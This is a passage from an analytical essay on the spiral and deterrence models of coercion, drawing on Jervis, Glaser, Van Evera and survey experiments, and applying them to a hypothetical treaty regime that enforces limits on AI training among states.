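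In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) warned that rising hostility on both sides does not prove the spiral model, because the hostility may reflect a conflict that existed from the start. Historians disagree about which explanation fits the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war, and that Britain and France turned a trivial dispute into a large war as each countered the other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected to win easily. In Richardson's model, Higonnet's account corresponds to large reaction terms (k and l) and Blainey's to large grievance terms (g and h).

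### Why governments misread the reaction

A government that understood how threatening it looked could allow for the other side's fear. In his MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Van Evera collects three explanations for why governments often fail to do this.

The psychological explanation is that leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, and where they admit to harshness, they believe the other side forced it on them. They also assume the other side sees their conduct the same way. When it reacts angrily, they think it is acting out of malice, knows it is in the wrong, and is testing whether they are bluffing. They therefore expect it to back down once they stand firm, so they choose a larger threat.

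In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, which Jervis quotes, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and said that anyone who felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression.

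Officials of an AI regime could easily reason the same way, because their penalties are supposed to fall only on violators. But an honest householder can rely on courts and police who have nothing to gain from taking his house, whereas a state under the draft treaty would answer to the United States and China, which would enforce the limits while competing with other states and each other for power.

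Acheson made a similar assumption in 1950, when American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. He said China would not intervene, because it understood that the United States was no threat to it. China did intervene, and American leaders concluded that only unremitting Chinese hostility could explain it. The American official Richard Perle later argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. He reasoned that it would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they were not. Jervis observed that this ignores the possibility that the build-up would alarm a peaceful Soviet Union.

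Conciliatory acts tend to attract less notice than threatening ones. American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, partly because a withdrawal is less dramatic than a new weapon or a crisis. An AI regime might likewise focus on one hidden cluster and hardly notice that the same state had quietly closed two others. Power may add to the problem. Pomeroy uses psychological research in *The Damocles Delusion* to argue that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feeling, which inflates the threats they perceive.

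Van Evera's nationalist explanation concerns the beliefs of whole societies. Schoolbooks and public speeches flatter the country's past to build patriotism, so people do not know how their country has harmed others. When another country objects to its conduct, the complaint seems unprovoked. Present-day rhetoric can also hide a country's effect on others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race appeals to policymakers because it offers a clear enemy and a prospect of victory, and that it then justifies the measures that make other countries insecure.

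The third explanation is that leaders misjudge how other states respond to threats. Political scientists say that a state "bandwagons" when it sides with a threatening power and "balances" when it resists one. Leaders who expect others to bandwagon will threaten them freely. Jervis accepted that states sometimes bandwagon, especially small ones that can do little to resist, but he thought leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will balance. An AI regime would threaten both small and large states, and its enforcers might wrongly conclude from an early success against a state too weak to resist that stronger states would also give in.

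### Three types of spiral

The right remedy for a spiral depends on its cause. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complained that Jervis had never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that this had hurt research. He distinguished spirals that arise from the security dilemma, from a false belief that threats produce obedience, and from ignorance of what the other side needs.

In a security-dilemma spiral, neither government misunderstands the other. Each knows that its measures will alarm the other and probably provoke a response, but it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera called this a tragedy and preferred to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts that rest on a mistake. Even if two governments understood each other's reasons perfectly, each might train a forbidden model because it couldn't check what the other was doing, and a speech about peaceful intentions would change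 little.

Van Evera named no remedy for this type, but Jervis had suggested several ways to make cooperation less risky. Inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of later ones, although it cannot guarantee that the other state's aims won't change. States can also split a large exchange into small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. An AI regime could, for instance, ask states to place a tenth of their chips under supervision at a time, with each state continuing only while all the others did the same.

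Another of his suggestions is to make the other side less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since it would then have less to fear from a surprise attack. But a less vulnerable state is also harder to coerce. The draft treaty would make complying states more vulnerable, because it gathers their chips where the coalition could disable them.

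The spiral is a blunder when leaders wrongly believe that threats make others comply. Because of this belief, they respond to each failed punishment with a harsher one. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and the American general Curtis LeMay. His remedy is for states to learn that others resist threats more often than they yield. An AI regime could apply this by deciding what result would count as failure before it imposes a sanction, so that officials could not treat every failure as a reason for more sanctions.

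In the remaining type, leaders injure the other side without realising it, because they do not know what its interests are or how far they extend. Van Evera cited the American advance to the Yalu and Russia's conduct before the Crimean War as examples. An enforcement regime could make this mistake if it demanded access to a data centre that also ran a country's air defences. The inspectors would be looking for a training run, but the government would think its rivals were mapping its defences. Each side would think the other's behaviour was unprovoked.

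As a remedy, Van Evera advised governments to stop giving flattering accounts of their own past conduct and to study how others see their interests. But Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that trying to take the other side's perspective carries its own risks. Sympathy can also mislead governments. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the origins of the First World War. Jervis thought their policy would have suited a Germany whose aims really were limited.

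### Two opposite effects of one threat

In the earlier compliance sum, a state with good inspectors on its territory values a forbidden run at 100 and expects a penalty of 108, so it complies. Suppose its government concludes from the threat that the regime's leading members want to keep the state weak. Complying now feels less safe, which adds 20 to the gain from violating. The gain rises to 120, more than the expected penalty of 108, so the state violates. The arithmetic is the same as for a state that doubts the regime's promise to leave it alone, except that here the threat created the doubt.

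The threat therefore increases both the penalty for violating, as in the deterrence model, and the value of violating, as in the spiral model. The larger effect determines whether the threat makes violating more or less attractive. If the added fear had been worth only 5, the same threat would have succeeded, with 108 against 105.

A regime that saw its threat fail might double the penalty, but a larger threat is likely to cause more fear. The table assumes that fear grows in proportion to the threatened penalty, at 20 for every 200, and that the chance of punishment after detection stays at 0.6. The figures are illustrative.

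| Chance of detection | Threatened penalty | Expected penalty | Gain including fear | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 108 | 120 | Violates |
| 0.9 | 400 | 216 | 140 | Complies |
| 0.1 | 200 | 12 | 120 | Violates |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 120 | 300 | Violates |

With good detection, each extra unit of threatened penalty adds 0.54 to the expected penalty and 0.1 to the fear, so a harsh enough threat eventually works. With poor detection, each unit adds only 0.06 to the expected penalty but still adds 0.1 to the fear, so every increase makes violation more attractive. If fear were left out, a penalty above about 1,667 could make up for a 0.1 chance of detection, but no penalty can when fear grows at this rate. If governments react roughly this way, severe threats against small hidden clusters are the most likely to backfire. Better inspection raises the expected penalty without a harsher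 threat, and it may also reduce the fear if it covers the state's rivals too.

The two effects can also arrive at different times. Jervis argued that if a state cannot make refusal the worst outcome for its opponent, coercion is likely to fail in the short run and be dangerous in the long run, because it convinces the opponent that the state is aggressive. A government might close a data centre this year because the penalty for refusing is too high, then spend the next five years making sure nobody can threaten it that way again.

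Carrying out a threat can give a state more reason to resist, even when neither side misjudges the other. In 1953, American intelligence agencies estimated how China and the Soviet Union would respond to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. They thought the Communists would probably agree if they faced a clear choice before new operations began, but that conceding would be much harder once operations were under way, because Communist prestige would then be at stake. An AI enforcement regime that had already disabled part of a country's computing capacity would face the same difficulty, since the government would lose prestige as well as its training run by conceding.

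A regime can use its own inspections to estimate its chance of detecting a violation. The fear its threats add is much harder to judge, because it depends on how another government sees the regime. Officials who believe that only the guilty have reason to worry will probably estimate that fear at close to zero.

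## Which states and situations does each model fit?

How much fear a threat adds depends on which state receives it and how exposed that state is. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis described the difference between the two models as mostly about intentions. Two officials might agree that a concession would embolden a confident aggressor and that a threat would alarm a frightened neighbour, yet give opposite advice because they disagree about which one they face. Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, warns American planners not to assume that every opponent will react to a threat like a generic rational actor. Scholars have therefore tried to identify in advance which features of a state and its surroundings determine whether a threat restrains or provokes it.

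### Greed and fear

Unlike the target in the spiral model, the target in the deterrence model wants more than it has and feels safe. Glaser (1992) argued in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that these features need not go together. He classified states separately by how insecure they are and by how "greedy" they are, meaning how far they want to expand for reasons other than safety.

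Glaser avoided the usual label "status quo power" because a state that is content with its borders may still start a war to protect them, so its neighbours may have to deter it. France's leaders in 1799, for example, wanted no new conquests, according to Jervis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, but they believed that only an offensive could protect the republic, and their neighbours still had to fight them. "Expansionist" can mislead too, because many authors also use it for states that expand only out of fear.

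Combining greed and insecurity gives four types of state:

- A secure security seeker has no reason to break a limit. A threat achieves nothing and may give it a first reason to worry.
- An insecure security seeker is the state in the spiral model. A threat confirms its fears, so it arms.
- A secure expansionist state is the state in the deterrence model. It has little fear for a threat to increase, so the main effect is to make expansion more expensive.
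- An insecure expansionist state fits neither model. A threat makes expansion more expensive and also gives the state another reason to expand.

Glaser treated both features as matters of degree, so most real states fall somewhere between these types.

A made-up example shows why the last type is awkward. Suppose a treaty bans a new missile that would cost 30 to build. An expansionist state expects to gain 50 by using the missile to pressure its neighbours, and a security seeker expects to gain nothing that way. Every state also values the missile as protection, at 10 if it feels safe and 60 if it does not.

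Each cell of the table compares the missile's value to the state with the cost of building it. A threat adds an expected penalty of 50 to that cost. It also adds 10 to the fear of a state that feels safe, and 60 to the fear of one that already suspects the threatener. Reassurance, such as letting the state inspect the threatener's own missiles, lowers an insecure state's fear to the level of a secure state's.

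| Type of state | No action | Threat alone | Reassurance alone | Threat and reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure security seeker | 10 against 30: complies | 20 against 80: complies | 10 against 30: complies | 20 against 80: complies |
| Insecure security seeker | 60 against 30: builds | 120 against 80: builds | 10 against 30: complies | 20 against 80: complies |
| Secure expansionist state | 60 against 30: builds | 70 against 80: complies | 60 against 30: builds | 70 against 80: complies |
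| Insecure expansionist state | 110 against 30: builds | 170 against 80: builds | 60 against 30: builds | 70 against 80: complies |

The insecure expansionist state builds the missile if it receives only a threat or only reassurance, but complies if it receives both together. A government that tried each separately would see both fail, and might wrongly conclude that only force would work.

The example makes this look easier than it is, because it assumes that reassurance doesn't make the threat less believable. If the secure expansionist state took the reassurance as a sign of weakness and halved its estimate of the penalty, it would expect to lose 55 by building and still gain 70 from the missile, so it would build. Jervis wrote in 1988 that a good policy should combine firmness with a real willingness to consider the other side's interests, and that neither governments nor academics had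 fully worked out how. Glaser noted that the same policy can be right for a state that is both greedy and insecure and for a state whose type nobody knows.

### States that are both expansionist and insecure

Japan had both motives when it attacked Russia in 1904. Its army put the chance of victory at one in two, and its navy expected to lose half its ships. In Jervis's account, the attack still made sense to Japan's leaders because their military position was getting worse and because a victory would increase their influence over their neighbours. A Russian threat would have raised the losses they expected from a war, but it would also have given them more reason to think that time was running out.

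Greed and fear can both come from a state's poor judgement of its own conduct. Glaser suggested that such a state may justify a land grab as self-defence and then come to believe the justification. It may also fail to see that other states allied against it because of its expansion, conclude that they were hostile from the start, and genuinely fear them.

Evidence that a state wanted a war doesn't show which model fits it. Some historians argue that Germany deliberately provoked the First World War in order to expand. Glaser replied that this would not refute the spiral model unless they also showed that Germany's motive was not insecurity. Insecure states can look very aggressive because they are less willing to compromise, take a harder line in crises and have more reason to attack before a rival grows stronger.

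People also tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Jervis drew on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20 per cent chance of $55, but most also prefer a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 to a certain loss of $10, although that gamble is worse on average. A threat that would have stopped a state from acquiring something may therefore fail to make the state give it up once it has it. Jervis thought that states which had recently suffered a loss would take unusually large risks to reverse it.

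A target's fear does not always work against the state making the threat. Glaser pointed out that a state practising compellence might want to make its target less secure and then offer to remove the danger if the target complies. The threat in the table could work this way only if the target believed that giving up the missile would end the added danger, and an insecure state is the least likely to believe such a promise.

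Glaser argued that a threat may also work by shifting power between factions in the target state, rather than by changing any leader's mind. Hardliners can point to the threat as proof that the other side is hostile. Moderates can answer that their own country's earlier aggression provoked it, but Glaser doubted that they could keep making that case for long unless the threatening state soon reciprocated restraint. He also thought that firmness towards hardliners was likely to backfire in a country whose institutions were poor at assessing foreign policy. A government that hears only from its generals, for example, might be less likely than a well-informed one to recognise that a threat is limited.

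### How the target sees itself

In his handout for MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera listed conditions that help decide between threats and concessions. He first asked whether the target is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because its demands are mostly a way of finding out whether others have noticed. But some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. Van Evera called them "neurotic Wilhelmine states", after the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II. A threat seems unprovoked to such a state, so he thought concessions might be safer.

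He applied similar reasoning to the target's claims. Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one, because the target can then expect concessions wherever it has no good case. However, if the target sincerely believes in a bad claim, it is less likely to see a concession as weakness and more likely to resent a refusal. In both conditions, the target's view of itself can matter more than an outsider's.

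Argentina's conduct before the Falklands war counts against this argument. Its government believed in its claim to the islands and still took Britain's earlier compromises as weakness. Sincere belief may make a state less likely to see compromise as weakness, but it evidently does not prevent it.

Van Evera thought it more dangerous to appease strong states than weak ones. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to believe that its threats frightened the other side into a concession. Strong states are also harder to coerce because they can better resist threats.

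His last condition is whether the thing demanded adds to the target's strength. If it does, conceding it can be dangerous even if the target was satisfied at first, because a stronger state may come to want more. A concession that confers prestige but little power carries less of this risk.

Van Evera wrote these conditions as propositions for students, and the handout includes no test of them. Most concern how a target will interpret a concession, so they are a better guide to when concessions are dangerous than to when threats are.

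### Vulnerable and less vulnerable states

A state's insecurity depends partly on its circumstances. In his 1978 article, Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable political system, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its aims and still have time to respond. Austria had powerful neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread. By the time an aggressor's aims were clear, Austria might already be in serious danger, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs. Even with equally peaceful aims, the two countries could have reacted very differently to the same threat.

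Jervis argued that states are easier to cooperate with when they would stay safe even if cheated. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought it had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets had the bomb first. A government that shares the supporters' view has a strong reason to continue a forbidden project whatever others threaten, because it sees falling behind as worse than the penalty.

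### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis built a more general scheme from two questions about military technology and geography. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Anything that slows an attacker down or exposes it to fire helps the defender, including oceans, mountains and fortifications.

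The balance between attack and defence affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to restore its safety. If defence has the advantage, a country can answer its neighbour's new arms with a smaller addition, which corresponds to the small reaction terms in Richardson's equations. If attack has the advantage, it must add more than its neighbour did, and the race can go on without limit. The equations fitted the years before 1914, which did not surprise Jervis, since most leaders then believed that attack had the advantage.

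The balance also affects crises, because if striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful government may attack when it thinks war is coming. Jervis compared this to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be armed, where each may shoot because waiting could be fatal.

The second question is whether a state can protect itself with weapons that are of little use for attack. If it can, it can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. The two questions together produce four "worlds":

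| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states can often all be safe at once |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, a security seeker buys the same weapons as an aggressor and may have to attack to protect itself. Europe before 1914 came closest, although its leaders failed to see that trenches and machine guns gave the defence a huge advantage. Ultimatums are most dangerous in this world because the target may strike before the deadline. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn considered them far too dangerous to issue for this reason. Jervis objected that Kahn had assumed striking first is always an advantage, which is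 not true where the defence is strong.

Most of history resembles the world in which defence has the advantage but preparations for attack and defence look alike. Fortifications help defenders, but armies and mobile guns can support either side. A threatener therefore can't learn much from the kind of weapons a state buys, though it can learn something from the quantity. A security seeker can often stay safe with fewer arms than its rival, and this restraint can show that it does not plan to attack. But a state with many arms may be frightened, and a threat would then make it buy more. Because defence is strong, the threatener at least has time to wait for better evidence.

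Where offensive and defensive preparations look different but attack has the advantage, peaceful states can buy purely defensive weapons, and others get a warning when a state starts to buy offensive ones. This works only if the attacker's advantage is modest, because a large advantage makes defence too expensive and even a peaceful state may then strike first.

Jervis thought the doubly stable world could have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood the weapons they already had. His nuclear example was two countries that keep their missiles on submarines. In the 1970s, these missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use for hunting the other side's submarines, so each country could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

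Jervis did not spell out what the scheme implies for threats. If offensive preparations are recognisable, a threat can target them alone, and a security seeker loses little by obeying. If they are not, any threat aimed at an aggressor's weapons also covers the weapons a security seeker relies on for protection.

Governments can sometimes move from a more dangerous world to a safer one. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a navy 60 per cent the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could no longer beat the American fleet far from home, and the American fleet could no longer easily reach Japan. By 1930, Japan was demanding 70 per cent in heavy cruisers. Its spokesman said that holding Japan to 60 per cent would make an American attack possible, and that the Japanese people would suspect the United States of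 wanting to keep that option.

### Do motives matter if nobody can be sure of them?

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists whose best-known member is the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, reject sorting states by motive. They argue that the lack of any authority above states drives them to gain as much power as they can. No state can be certain what another intends, or what its next government will intend, so a prudent state prepares for the worst. If this is right, security seekers and expansionist states behave in much the same way, and anyone threatening them would gain little by telling them apart.

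Glaser replied that uncertainty is different from ignorance. In a 2011 article for George Washington University's GW Research, he observed that the United States worries much more about a potential Iranian nuclear weapon than about Britain's existing ones. American officials cannot be certain of either country's motives, but they consider Britain very likely to be a security seeker. A government that puts the chance of facing an expansionist state at 10 per cent has good reason to act differently from one that puts it at 90 per cent.

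Glaser also argued that preparing for the worst is not always prudent. In his theory, a state should consider its own motives, the military conditions and what it knows about its rival's motives, and some combinations of these make competition the best choice even for a security seeker. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he accepted that some situations require a state to arm. But he judged that states had made themselves less safe than the alternatives would have in three cases, which were Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

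This reply works better against the claim that motives are unknowable than against the worry that they may change. How much a change matters depends on military conditions. A state with strong defences can trust its neighbour for now and rearm if a more dangerous government takes over, but a state that could lose everything in a surprise attack runs a much greater risk by doing so. The offensive realist's advice therefore suits Jervis's doubly dangerous world much better than his other three worlds.

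### Can attack be told from defence?

Other critics attack the scheme itself. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German invasion of France in 1940, but the French could have used tanks to cut off the advance. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Aggressors also build defences. Hitler built a line of forts in the west, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that countries in central Europe would change their policies once France could not enter Germany.

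The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered at the time that practical people could recognise clear cases of offensive and defensive weapons even without a sharp line between them. Jervis agreed and suggested mobility as a rough test. Fortifications and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy its land. Most delegations at the talks accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker, since a defender has no fortifications to break through. The test works less well for ships and aircraft. Glaser thought that where it fails, arms control with adequate inspection could still help by assuring each side that it would not fall behind in an arms race.

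A harder objection to answer is that nobody can tell in advance whether attack or defence has the advantage. Mearsheimer considered arguments from the offence-defence balance close to circular, and history partly supports him. In 1914, European leaders expected a short war of movement but ended up in trench warfare. Many expected trench warfare again in 1939, but France fell within weeks of the German attack in 1940. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of the defence, then began to doubt it. Jervis admitted that there was no simple way to determine the balance.

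This is a serious weakness for predicting a war's outcome, but it matters less for predicting how a state will react to a threat, because the state acts on what its leaders believe. Their beliefs about attack and defence often appear in their war plans and purchases, even when those beliefs are wrong.

The table shows what each condition predicts if the others stay the same. In practice, several conditions will apply to one state, and their predictions may conflict.

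| Condition | Likely response to a threat | Likely response to a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to expand and feels safe | Complies if the expected penalty is large enough | Demands more |
| Wants only safety and feels insecure | Arms or hides its work | Accepts limits if it feels protected |
| Wants to expand and feels insecure | Sees a higher price but also more reason to resist | Feels safer but still wants gains, so a credible penalty is needed too |
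| Knows it is an aggressor | Tests whether the threat is real | Infers weakness |
| Believes its claims are just | Resents the threat and is more likely to resist | Less likely to infer weakness |
| Is strong | Better able to resist | More likely to credit its own pressure |
| Would gain power from what it demands | Depends on the other conditions | May widen its aims as its power grows |
| Would have to give up something it already holds | Takes larger risks to keep it | Has less reason to gamble |
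| Would suffer badly if others cheated | Reacts early, on uncertain evidence | Wants strong guarantees before it accepts limits |
| Attack has the advantage | Arms quickly and may strike first | Hesitates, because a mistake could be fatal |
| Defence has the advantage | Can wait and respond with restraint | Can accept limits at less risk |
| Offensive and defensive preparations look alike | Feels threatened even if it only wants protection | Cannot easily prove that its aims are peaceful |
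| Offensive and defensive preparations look different | Has little to fear if it wants only protection and the penalty covers only offensive weapons | Can show peaceful aims by keeping to defensive weapons |

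## What do experiments show about how people respond to coercion?

Most of these predictions come from theory and historical examples. When a threatened government arms, nobody can observe what it would have done without the threat. Survey experiments can supply that comparison for individuals, though not for governments. Researchers randomly assign many people to read descriptions of a crisis that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a large difference in their answers can be attributed to that detail.

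Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, used this method to test whether a threat or an act of force can increase the target's resolve, an effect they call provocation. Earlier research on public opinion gave them reason to expect the opposite. American support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount, roughly with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so it drops about as much between 10 and 100 deaths as between 100 and 1,000.

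### One dispute, five versions

In February 2016, the researchers recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website for small paid tasks. All of them read about a tense dispute in the East China Sea. The United States claimed the right to conduct military operations there, while China wanted to restrict American access because most of the area lay within its declared air defence zone. The control group read nothing more, while everyone else also read about one of four recent incidents.

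| Version | Incident | Respondents | Would use force to assert the American claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 357 | 40% |
| Near miss | A Chinese plane makes several close passes and almost hits an American plane | 352 | 46% |
| Collision | The Chinese plane hits the American plane on its third pass, and the American pilot dies | 380 | 58% |
| Attack | A Chinese plane shoots down an American plane that China accuses of trespassing, and the pilot dies | 350 | 64% |
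| Accident | An American plane on routine operations crashes in a storm, and the pilot dies | 322 | No clear difference from control |

The attack raised support for force from a minority to a clear majority. It also raised the share of people who would accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 per cent, some economic loss from 57 to 66 per cent, and some American military deaths from 27 to 38 per cent. The share who would press the claim whatever the risk of war rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

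People who read about the attack also expected more Americans to die in the dispute than the control group did. Under the deterrence model, this should have made them more willing to back down. The researchers also told half the respondents that the United States was militarily stronger than China in the region and the other half that it was weaker. Reading about the attack changed people's resolve six to ten times as much as this information about military strength did.

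### Why resolve rose

The jump in American support for war with Japan after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 does not prove that the harm itself strengthened anyone's resolve. The attack also revealed how far Japan would go, so Americans may have decided Japan was more dangerous than they had thought. Or they may always have been willing to fight if Japan broke the peace. The experiment addresses this second possibility by asking people directly how much they would risk.

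New information is harder to rule out as an explanation. Respondents who read about the attack thought China more likely to be planning a military expansion than the control group did, so part of their extra resolve may have been a reaction to what the attack revealed. The researchers therefore compared the collision with the near miss. The Chinese pilot flies dangerously in both, and luck decides whether the planes touch. Respondents drew much the same conclusions about China's plans and strength from both versions, yet the collision raised support for force by 12 percentage points and the share willing to bear economic costs from 58 to 66 per cent. Tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war also seemed to rise, but the increases could be due to chance.

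The storm scenario tests whether respondents were reasoning from sunk costs, which means persisting with something because of what they have already put into it or lost. If they wanted to stand firm so that a pilot's death would not be wasted, his death in a storm on the same deployment should also have raised their resolve. It did not do so on any of the four measures.

Dafoe and colleagues conclude that the best remaining explanation is honour and reputation. A country that yields after an adversary has hurt it may invite further challenges, and its people may also find it shameful to yield. The evidence for honour is stronger than the evidence for reputation. Both the attack and the collision made respondents care much more about "punishing China" and less about avoiding a costly conflict. Respondents also cared more about honouring the pilot when he died in a confrontation than when he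 died in a storm. But the attack only slightly increased their sense that America's reputation was at stake, and the collision did not increase it.

This matters to anyone making threats because a government that worries only about its reputation might back down if it could do so quietly, whereas a government can want revenge even when nobody is watching. However, the design cannot separate wounded honour from plain anger, because the storm used for comparison cannot be punished. The researchers doubt that anyone can yet separate calculation, culture and emotion in such reactions.

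### Harm suffered and penalties announced

The incidents in this experiment were mostly harm that people had already suffered, not penalties that an adversary had threatened. China did not, in any version, warn that it would shoot down the next plane and leave the United States to decide whether to send one. The deterrence model is about that kind of warning, so the experiment does not refute it. In AI enforcement, the attack more closely resembles sabotage that kills an engineer at a data centre than a letter warning that chip deliveries will stop.

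The near-miss version most resembles a threat, since it involves danger and pressure but no loss. Support for force was six points higher in that group than in the control group, a gap that chance alone could produce with about 350 people in each group. Most of the provocation in the collision version therefore seems to have come from the death.

A bare threat may also provoke some resistance. Powers and Altman (2023), in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, attribute this to reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when somebody tries to restrict it. Reactance could make a government resist just because the AI regime had told it to stop, even if the penalty were mild and nobody had been hurt.

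Unlike the spiral model, this requires no fear. A government that felt safe might still resent an order. Proof that its rivals were obeying the limits would calm a frightened government, but would do less for one that objected to taking orders at all.

### Threats that lowered resistance

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied an announced threat in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). In March 2018, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses.

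The experiment randomly varied two facts: whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more concessions. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer.

| Respondents' answers | China is militarily superior | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
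| Belief that China would leave American forces alone if the United States complied (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Resolve to reject the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

When China had superior power, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise not to punish compliance less believable. The effect on the threat was larger, and respondents became less willing to resist. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it reduced willingness to resist by about 13 per cent. Ordinary people therefore seem to consider the risk of being punished even if they obey, as the state did in the earlier compliance calculation.

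The result partly supports the deterrence model, since it shows that people resist a threat less when the country making it is stronger. But every respondent read the threat, so the result doesn't show whether they would have been more willing to give up the islands if China had asked without threatening.

The typical respondent also thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so superior power had plenty of room to make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues point out that if a threat is already believable, extra power may add little credibility while further weakening the promise. An AI regime led by the United States and China could easily be in that position.

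Surveys ask people what a government should do, with nothing at stake for them, whereas in laboratory games their choices affect how much money they earn. Yoder and Haynes have also used such games to study reassurance. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had pairs of people play for money. In one version of their game, the mover can share, which gives her $7 and the responder $13, or grab. If she grabs, the responder can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. In some sessions, the responder could send the mover a message before she chose.

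A responder who cares only about money would never punish, since $3 is better than nothing, so any threat he sends ought to be empty. Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that anger can make it real. In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between what he expected to get and the most he can still get. He values each outcome at:

own payoff − θ × frustration × other player's payoff

Here θ is how strongly frustration makes the responder want to hurt the other player. Suppose he expected the mover to share and so expected $13. He can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3.

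The threat works by changing what the players expect. Once the responder has warned the mover and thinks she believes him, he expects her to share, so a grab would make him angry enough to punish. In the experiment, threats did change the players' expectations, made costly punishment more common, and deterred movers from grabbing.

The researchers also considered whether a threat could anger the mover into defiance. If she was hoping for $17, a threat might frustrate her enough that she would grab just to deprive the responder of his $13. They proved that this cannot be a stable outcome if both players predict each other correctly. A responder who foresaw the defiance would not be frustrated by it, so he would not punish her, and she could get her $17. Governments in a spiral often predict each other badly, so the proof does little to rule out defiance between them.

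The game has no equivalent of an arms race, because neither player can grow stronger. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports two experiments in which people could increase their power to coerce each other. Aggression deterred their partners when this build-up was expensive but not when it was cheap, though the results at a medium cost did not fit the prediction. If states behave similarly, a threat is more likely to fail against a government that can quickly assemble a hidden cluster from chips it already owns than against one that would first have to build a chip factory.

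### Imagining the other side's view

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, used a survey experiment in China and the United States to test whether taking the other side's perspective makes people less inclined to escalate, as it might if spirals come from misreading the other side. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking among ordinary people, especially the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation.

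The effect of imagining a rival's position seems to depend on what people already believe about the rival. Someone who suspects it is frightened may realise how alarming a threat would be, while someone who thinks it is hostile may just imagine its hostile plans more vividly. An AI regime therefore could not rely on this exercise to make suspicious officials more careful. Those officials might first need new evidence about the other state, such as an inspection report.

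In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people instinctively favour retaliation and the deterrence model, but move towards diplomacy and cooperation when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts from American foreign policy officials.

An AI regime's officials might have to decide under similar pressure if a forbidden training run were already under way. Their instinct to respond firmly may be right, since some states do need firmness, but in a hurry they might respond that way whichever type of state they faced.

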